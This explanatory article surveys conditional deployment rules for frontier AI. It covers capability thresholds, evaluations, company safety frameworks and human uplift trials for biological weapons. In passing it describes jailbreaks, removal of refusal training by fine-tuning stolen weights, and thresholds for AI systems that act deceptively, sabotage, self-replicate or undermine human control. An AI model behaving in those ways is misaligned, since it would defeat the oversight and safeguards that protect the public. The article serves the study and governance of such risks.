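# Conditional deployment rules in AI standards: testing for dangerous capabilities and withholding release until safeguards are in place

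## What a conditional deployment rule is and where the idea came from

A conditional deployment rule, also called an if-then commitment, bars a developer from deploying an AI model with a named dangerous capability until specified safeguards are in place. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could lead to severe harm. Since 2023 such rules have appeared in company policies and joint industry pledges, and researchers have proposed writing them into technical standards and laws.

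Under one conditional deployment rule, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may not release it until determined users reliably fail to get that help and the model is secure against theft. Karnofsky (2024) worked through this example in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his version, a developer that cannot meet both conditions should not even store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once there are signs that the capability is close.

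### The parts of the rule

The rule has six parts: a capability, a threshold, a test, safeguards, a hold and a decision-maker.

The capability in the example is expert advice on chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make such weapons, and even fewer want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the limit on skill. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most company policies cover these weapons along with radiological and nuclear ones, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous behaviour. Some cyberattacks exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that the provider does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. A model that could find and exploit such flaws would let attackers into systems before the provider could repair them.

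The capability threshold is the written level at which the safeguards become mandatory. "Could guide a novice" is too vague, because two testers might disagree about who counts as a novice and how much guidance is enough. Karnofsky, who calls the threshold a "tripwire", makes it more precise by requiring a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

A capability evaluation then tests what the model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build and release a weapon to settle the question, so they use easier tasks as stand-ins. A careful rule includes a safety margin by requiring safeguards when results put the model near the threshold, even if it is not clearly past it.

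The example needs two safeguards because there are two ways around a model's restrictions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can get around that training with a jailbreak, a prompt or pattern of dialogue designed to make the model answer anyway. The usual check is red-teaming, in which a dedicated team attacks the model to find weaknesses. Finding none does not prove that the model has none because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model has.

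The other way to get around the restrictions is to steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data. Karnofsky cites experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the refusal training in Meta's Llama 2 models this way. Jailbreak-proof training would therefore achieve little if the weights leaked.

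An open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, creates the same exposure as theft. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding such releases for any model past the threshold. But he leaves the question open because open models have large benefits, such as letting outside researchers study risks without depending on a company for access.

The hold is the period in which the developer withholds deployment or further development because a required safeguard is missing. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, committed to pause scaling its models or delay their deployment whenever it could build models for which it could not yet follow the matching safety procedures. The commitment covers development as well as release because a dangerous model can do harm before release if it is stolen or if staff misuse it.

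Finally, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough and when the hold can end. So far, the developer's own staff have usually made these decisions. At the chip company NVIDIA, a business unit leader approves models in the second-highest risk tier, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, approves those in the highest. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way for outsiders to validate a developer's judgement before release. Much of the argument over these rules is about this lack of outside validation.

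### Bans, duties to assess, and computing power

Unlike a conditional deployment rule, a ban on a capability forbids anyone to build or release a model that has it, whatever safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits for risks that its signatories consider universally unacceptable. In 2023, Anthropic aimed to make more dangerous models safe to use rather than prohibit them, reasoning that they would probably also have more powerful beneficial uses.

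In practice the two forms overlap. A hold amounts to a ban until someone knows how to build the required safeguard. Some company policies also include flat prohibitions in their highest tiers. Meta's framework, for example, rules out release for models in its "high" tier and calls for stopping development in its "critical" tier.

A general duty to assess risk requires a developer to test its model and record the results. The developer could report that the model helps novices build weapons and release it immediately without breaking the duty. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper by 25 researchers, urged governments to attach enforceable consequences to assessments, rather than only requiring companies to report test results shortly before deployment.

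A rule triggered only by computing power does not test what a model can do. Such a rule is attractive because a developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that regulators might start by looking at models trained with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any model had used by then. They treated the figure as a first filter, because better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. Although computing power is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, a conditional deployment rule can still use it to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, scheduled evaluations at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better algorithms.

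### Four kinds of document

A company can put the rule into its safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. Because the company knows its own models, it can write the rule in detail. It can adopt the policy without anyone else's agreement. It can also revise the policy alone, as several companies have since done.

A joint pledge commits several companies to a common outline. It extends conditional rules to developers that might never have written a framework on their own, but so far such pledges have let each signatory choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

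Formal technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and here they would mainly serve to define terms. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects complaints that company thresholds are too vague to work as triggers. For example, reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model provides "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of the lesser capabilities that make up a dangerous one, which every company's framework could adopt by reference. Such a standard has no legal force unless a contract or law gives it some. Since the 1980s, European product-safety law has had legislators set broad requirements, such as that a product be "sufficiently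 robust", and left the technical detail to standards.

A statute can impose a conditional deployment rule on companies that have not adopted one voluntarily. Anderljung and colleagues describe two ways to enforce such a statute. A supervisory authority can punish breaches with fines or by barring the company from the market. Alternatively, the law can require a licence before wide deployment, as it does for medicines, so that the government decides whether to withhold release. They thought licensing might suit models that pose a severe risk to public safety, but would have been an excessive burden for the models of 2023. Existing statutes such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mandate some disclosure of risks.

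Karnofsky expected a rough sequence in which companies would experiment with voluntary versions of the rule for a year or two, standards bodies and outside auditors would adopt what worked, and regulators would then write the proven parts into law.

### From regulatory proposal to industry pledge

The idea took shape over about fourteen months. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group drawn from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that the results of a risk assessment should decide whether and how a developer may deploy a model. They sketched four outcomes:

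- A model with no severe risk, such as a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions, needs no additional restriction.
- If tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the developer limits who can receive the weights and monitors the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds guardrails, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning.
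- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not deploy the model, and it considers deleting it.

Their example of the last case is an assistant that can design new pathogens capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order their manufacture by itself.

Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general form of such a policy, in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue before those protections improve. METR added that it did not expect voluntary commitments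 to be enough.

Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter handling for more dangerous organisms. Its AI Safety Levels are cumulative in the same way, with each level adding to the requirements of those below it. Level 1 covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 applies when access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or when a model shows a low level of autonomous capability. It requires much stronger security, as well as intensive expert red-teaming before release.

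The analogy with biosafety levels fails at the top of the scale. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, so scientists can study them and write precautions to fit. The higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built, so Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model. This promise keeps the rule from becoming outdated, but it also means that the company writes the next threshold when it already has a commercial interest in where that threshold is set.

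The British government was promoting the same approach under the name "responsible capability scaling", as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* records, and put it on the programme of its AI Safety Summit that November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, described each safety level as having an "if-then structure" and called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024.

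At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the pledge set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to continue only if the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. These thresholds are levels of risk, but company frameworks mostly use levels of capability as a proxy, so each signatory still had to work out which capabilities would produce an intolerable risk. Governments made a weaker commitment, with 27 nations agreeing to work together on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

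The companies were due to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed only three relatively detailed ones, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. Seventeen Chinese companies made a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024.

Karnofsky's September 2024 paper took "if-then commitments" as its title, a term he credits to an article that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* that May. They used it to describe what companies should promise until regulation was ready. Karnofsky supplied a full worked example and a general argument for such commitments. He is not a neutral party, as he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.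 He also worked with METR in 2023 to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them in public.

### The argument for "if"

Karnofsky's central argument is that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should follow if it does. Someone who expects models to reach the weapons threshold within a year can support the rule because it will soon force precautions, while someone who expects that to take several decades, or never happen, can support it because until then it requires little beyond testing. Bengio and colleagues made the same point about legislation in their *Science* article, arguing that requirements tied to capability milestones tighten automatically if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

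Conditional rules also suit a technology whose specific capabilities are hard to predict. Amodei asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous ability, such as supersonic speed. In that industry, it would make more sense to tie new precautions to test results than to a fixed date. Conditional rules help with planning too. Amodei said that Anthropic's security and red-teaming teams, among others, had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the level 3 requirements in time.

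In September 2024, Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to his threshold. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues recounts that during 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies took these precautions even though the tests had not demonstrated that capability. Anyone who had accepted the rule on the assumption that its condition was remote had about a year before the safeguards began to cost money.

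Conditional rules leave open a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. *Taking control* (2023), a critique of responsible scaling policies, objected that these policies presume a model is safe until someone proves otherwise and let the company decide how much risk is worth running. It argued that waiting for a warning sign defeats the purpose when the risk is human extinction. Karnofsky grants part of this. He writes that no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough. A wide safety margin narrows the disagreement but holds back some harmless models.

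Some people also doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's costs and benefits in advance, and Karnofsky's example simply assumes that the rule's benefits exceed its costs. He thinks conditional rules make sense only for a small number of discrete catastrophes that precautions could prevent. Harms that build up through many smaller incidents may have no clear threshold, and he thinks it may be better to watch for those and respond as they appear.

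## Choosing the capability and writing the threshold

A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, most of them harmless, so a drafter needs a way to pick out the few that belong in the rule. Drafters usually start with a threat model, which describes who might cause a severe harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff analyse the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then set each "critical capability level" at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm by one of those paths.

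### Finding the step that AI makes easier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so the drafter has to ask what stops people now. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that for some weapons the main obstacle is expertise, which a model could supply as advice. Someone with the right training could plausibly make such weapons on a modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials.

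The same advice would matter much less if materials were the main obstacle. Karnofsky accepts that strict controls on precursor materials and DNA synthesis might keep the risk low even if a capable model were widely used. The threat model therefore depends on facts about the world as well as about AI, and a drafter should revisit the threshold when those facts change.

A state weapons programme already employs trained scientists, but it may lack the few world-class specialists who could design something new. The advice a novice needs would add little to such a programme. For this reason, both Karnofsky and Anthropic write one threshold for novices making known weapons and a separate, higher one for skilled teams developing advanced weapons.

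### Criteria for choosing a capability

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely, with thresholds and required safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers have, or can build, evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
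- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Karnofsky also has five criteria, and OpenAI's first three have close counterparts among them. His damage threshold is lower and depends on likelihood. He requires either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He also looks for capabilities that might emerge relatively soon, which keeps the list short, and whose safeguards would be hard to build. If a quick, cheap measure would remove a risk, the developer can take it now and doesn't need a conditional rule.

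He has no separate test for irreversibility, but he counts only the damage that would remain after society has reacted. For example, a model that is good at fraud might cause some early losses, but banks would then spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI. The total damage might then stay below his threshold. The same capability would probably not meet OpenAI's criteria because the harm is neither immediate nor irremediable.

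Requiring a capability to be measurable is the most awkward of these criteria, because it can exclude a danger for being hard to test. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. OpenAI moved these capabilities to a second list of "research categories", for which it works on threat models and tests but sets no threshold. That is a reasonable place for a danger that meets every criterion except measurability, provided that someone is responsible for moving it back to the tracked list.

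The criteria leave room for judgement, as the treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should still act even if society must act too. Google DeepMind still has an "exploratory" level for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Karnofsky makes the danger measurable by narrowing it to the cost of changing a vote, which researchers already estimate for television advertising and canvassing. This measure would give a clear result, but it could miss a model that manipulates one important official.

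Biological weapons cause much less disagreement. In a post on its work in this area, Anthropic observed that every safety framework from a leading AI company refers to them, and described the scenarios as low in probability and high in impact.

### How three companies word their thresholds

The table below paraphrases three companies' thresholds in the areas their frameworks most often share. At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's "tracked" level covers harm that is significant but less than severe. The Anthropic column comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

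| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | **High:** gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. **New weapons:** replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | **Critical:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". **Tracked:** helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm.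 |
| **Hacking** | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** without human help, develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. | No threshold. | **Critical:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
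| **Automated AI research** | **High:** has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. | **Acceleration:** developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. **Automation:** could do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. |

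Companies that choose capabilities separately may set different levels, but the most consequential difference is whether they include a capability at all. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level for hacking. That skill alone would not cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most detailed entry in the first row. Its footnotes describe the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model replaces specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match its threat model.

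Most weapons thresholds describe a model that advises a person. OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers a model that does the work itself using connected laboratory equipment. A drafter could easily forget this case, and a threshold written only about advice might not cover it.

Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns sabotage by the AI system itself. A system crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceptively enough that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Because the definition includes access and reliance, an unchanged model could cross the threshold if a company gave it a more sensitive job. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a tracked level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that staff cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine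 human control.

Anthropic's thresholds are also less binding, legally and in practice, than their wording suggests. Since February 2026 they have been part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Anthropic's numbers for automated research

Automated research is hard to define because developers already use AI in their work, and the danger is the pace of progress that might result. Anthropic uses two tests, and meeting either is enough to cross the threshold.

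The first is whether its models could fully replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the test. The allowance prevents a company from treating full automation as harmless because it is still somewhat expensive. But the word "entire" makes the test hard to meet, since models that did nine-tenths of the work and left the rest to people would fall short.

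The second test is whether the pace of progress in AI capabilities has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings about that much. An 18-fold gain would fall far short. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort may yield less than twice the progress.

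Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would have expected and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

OpenAI's corresponding figure is a fivefold speed-up over 2024. Progress at three times the normal pace could meet Anthropic's second test but not OpenAI's speed measure, although the two companies use different baselines. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". Its acceleration level is also written in the past tense, so a model reaches that level only after developers have used the model to speed up progress. OpenAI calls its speed measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman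 research scientist. A drafter who wants safeguards in place before the acceleration begins needs something like that leading indicator.

Anthropic changed its test again in July 2026 to settle a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools but stays constant with them. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could come to do most of the research without meeting either test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it found that some components were already becoming automated while humans remained involved.

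### One threshold, term by term

A threshold worded as "the model helps with biological weapons" would not separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, because microbiology textbooks and search engines also help with such weapons.

Karnofsky's wording defines the harm as producing and releasing a weapon that could plausibly be catastrophically damaging. This excludes small poisonings and models that can explain how to grow a pathogen but not how to spread it. It does not list which pathogens count. A drafter could add a list, but a public list of the most suitable agents would help attackers, so the testers may have to keep it confidential.

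**The actor.** The threshold describes a person with a college education but no deep relevant expertise or experience, so a trained virologist succeeding with the model's help would not show that the model has crossed it. "College education" covers both biology and literature graduates, who might need very different amounts of help. Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which is narrower but still includes both biologists and software engineers. Anthropic also covers groups, whereas Karnofsky describes a single actor. This difference matters because three graduates with different skills might together succeed at something none of them could do alone.

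Karnofsky's illustrative figures for the attacker's resources are about $50,000 and six months. These exclude a state programme and help a tester decide what equipment a realistic trial should include. They don't specify whether the value of a university laboratory counts towards the $50,000 if the attacker already has access to it. If laboratory services become cheaper, the same sum will also buy a more capable attack.

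To meet the threshold, a model must advise the actor interactively, as effectively as a human expert would. This is a much higher standard than answering exam questions, since a remote expert could look at photographs of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Like most thresholds about advice, this one doesn't cover a model that runs the equipment itself.

Karnofsky suggests defining a substantial chance of success as more than 10 percent. Without a figure, one tester might call a 2 percent chance substantial while another might require 50 percent. The figure applies to each person who makes a serious attempt, so the number of attacks to expect also depends on how many people try. With few volunteers, it is hard to tell whether the chance exceeds 10 percent. If two out of 20 succeeded at a harmless equivalent of the task, the observed rate would be 10 percent, but the true rate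 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

Because a person might have some chance of success without the model, Karnofsky's ideal experiment includes a control group with search engines and textbooks but no access to the model. The drafter must also decide whether the control group may use older AI models. Suppose it may, and successive models raise the chance of success from 2 percent to 6, then 10, then 14. Each adds only four percentage points to what was already available, so a rule triggered by a five-point increase would never apply, even though the total increase is 12 points. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

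Put together, the threshold might read:

> A model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give a college-educated person with $50,000, six months and no specialist training more than a 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and if that chance is at least twice what the same person would have with the tools of 2021.

Karnofsky gives no figure for the increase over the control group. Doubling is arbitrary, but any fixed number is easier to apply than "meaningful" help. He presents his own figures as examples for whoever adopts the rule to adjust to their own risk tolerance.

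Nobody can safely test this threshold directly, so Karnofsky recommends writing a "limit eval" alongside each threshold, meaning the hardest relevant test that testers could carry out in principle. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. If a model passes, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and he thinks the developer should then act as though the model may well have it.

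### Computing power, expected harm and incidents as triggers

A rule triggered by computing power alone would be simpler to write than a capability threshold, but it could miss some gains in capability. OpenAI reported in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less additional training than before. So its framework also covers smaller models derived from larger ones when they show unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic's 2024 policy did not rely on computing power alone even to schedule tests. It also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model since its main training run.

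Expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, is closer to what the rule is meant to limit. Google DeepMind words its misuse thresholds this way. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes looking for scenarios in which the model gives attackers enough "uplift", or added ability, to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Such a threshold can cover an attack that nobody listed, and it takes account of society's defences.

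However, a tester cannot calculate expected harm from a test result alone. Suppose that a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points and that a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. If one person attempts an attack every ten years, the added expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. If one person tries every hundred years, it is $1 billion a year. The test result is the same in both cases, but the expected harm differs tenfold because it depends on how often people attempt attacks, which no test of the model can measure. Google DeepMind also attaches no figure to "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

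Karnofsky uses estimates of damage to decide which capabilities deserve a threshold, then writes the threshold in terms of what a model can do. This approach seems better because experts can argue about the number of likely attackers while they are drafting the rule, when they have time and no finished model is waiting for release.

Waiting for incidents would avoid speculation, since nobody could dispute that the harm was possible. This suits dangers like fraud, but not pandemics, where the first incident could itself be catastrophic. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Incidents are still useful for correcting a rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, after a breach involving Hugging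 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after Astra had come close to the Critical level for hacking.

### When the wording turns out to be wrong

Any list of named capabilities covers only the dangers that someone thought of. Anthropic's record of changes gives this objection some support, but it also shows that rules can be stricter than necessary. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss emerging risks and partly because they could be too strict. It also withdrew a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. It had set the threshold while still learning about the threats, and later decided that this level did not justify the stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it abandoned its promise to define each new safety level before reaching the one below.

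A drafter can reduce surprises by adding thresholds for general abilities. Karnofsky mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight, which could contribute to many harms, including some that nobody has described. But useful models need some of the same abilities, so a low threshold would catch nearly all of them. Regular review is less disruptive, but it lets the company loosen a threshold just as its models approach it. If the company publishes the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change, as Anthropic does in outline, outsiders can at least see which way the threshold has moved.

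Ambiguity is harder to notice in advance. Karnofsky points out that vague thresholds caused little trouble while models failed even easy tests, because a model that failed was far from the threshold on almost any interpretation. The interpretation starts to matter only when models do well. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, for example, refers to "many" hardened systems without saying how many. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, it announced 25 days later that Astra met it. A drafter should expect such a period of doubt and decide beforehand what the developer must do during it. The cautious choice is to treat a model as having crossed the threshold as soon as the developer can no longer rule it out, and to lift the resulting requirements only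 if further testing shows that it has not.

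## Testing whether the model has crossed the threshold

Nobody can safely run the test that the draft threshold for biological weapons describes, so testers run easier ones and reason from the results. Rule writers need to know how much each substitute can prove.

### From the ideal experiment to the question set

Karnofsky lists four kinds of test, from the most informative to the most practical. The ideal is a randomised controlled trial of the real task. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the model, so a large enough difference between them and the control group must come from the model. Such a trial would measure both the success rate with the model and the increase over the control group, which is all that is needed to apply the draft threshold, but it would involve making biological weapons.

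In a laboratory trial, volunteers with and without the model attempt the hardest steps using harmless stand-ins, such as a virus that does not spread between people. If novices succeed with the model and fail without it, the model can supply the practical skill those steps require. The trial does not show that the same people could manage the steps it leaves out, such as obtaining the dangerous materials. Testers also have to argue that working with the stand-in is about as hard as working with the dangerous material.

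Finding a good harmless stand-in for a dangerous task takes work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Within two attempts, four of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, as did three of the five who had only the internet. The groups' results differed by only one person, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

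The task was also too easy to reveal much, because most of the control group could do it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, and suggest making an ordinary procedure harder with tight time limits or mislabelled samples. They also want the task to be safe even when people do it wrong, to resemble what the attacker in the threat model would do, and to be split into segments so that people who fail one can still attempt later ones.

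Testers can also run a trial without AI. Volunteers in one group message a human expert who plays the part of a future model, while the others work alone. The trial tests the threat model but doesn't measure what any existing model can do. If expert advice barely helps novices, a threshold based on expert advice addresses the wrong obstacle. If it does help, testers can use the transcripts to find where it helped and turn those moments into questions for a model. For example, they can show the model a photograph of a stalled experiment and ask what went wrong.

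Automated question sets are the cheapest and most common test. Software puts the questions to the model and marks the answers, so testers can repeat the test for every new version. Answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. A model that cannot answer the questions is therefore unlikely to be a competent adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would be one, because the model may give the textbook answer and still fail to detect that a novice has contaminated the cells.

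### Why "cannot rule out" became the trigger

Question sets were useful only while models did badly on them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by an organiser of one laboratory trial. A model that passes an easy test might be dangerous or might just be good at answering test questions, and the harder test that could distinguish the two takes months.

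METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models trail the leaders, requires safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability, or if there is no reasonably strong evidence that it lacks that capability. To rule a capability out, testers must find a task that any model with the capability could almost certainly do, and show that their own model cannot do it even when they try hard to make it succeed. A committee at the company and an outside organisation review the evidence and decide which capabilities it rules out.

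Whether poor testing favours release depends on what triggers the safeguards. If they apply only once someone has proved the danger, a small, noisy trial makes release more likely, because it will rarely find a statistically significant effect. If they apply until someone has ruled the danger out, the same trial leaves them in force, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better one. The second rule largely answers the complaint that such policies presume a model is safe.

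Taken literally, however, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, since no test can completely exclude a capability. METR's "reasonably strong evidence" is as open to dispute as "meaningful" help is in a threshold. A drafter can do better by setting a statistical standard, such as requiring testers to be 95 percent confident that a novice's chance of success is below 10 percent.

### What the human trials found

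Researchers often call trials of AI assistance "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift study" as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity being estimated. Any of the trials below would satisfy a rule that only required an uplift study, even though they measured quite different things.

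In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

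Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

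That null result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. The trial therefore could not show whether AI had doubled a novice's chances, which is the increase that the draft threshold specifies. Its tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished, the opposite of the problem in the Los Alamos pilot.

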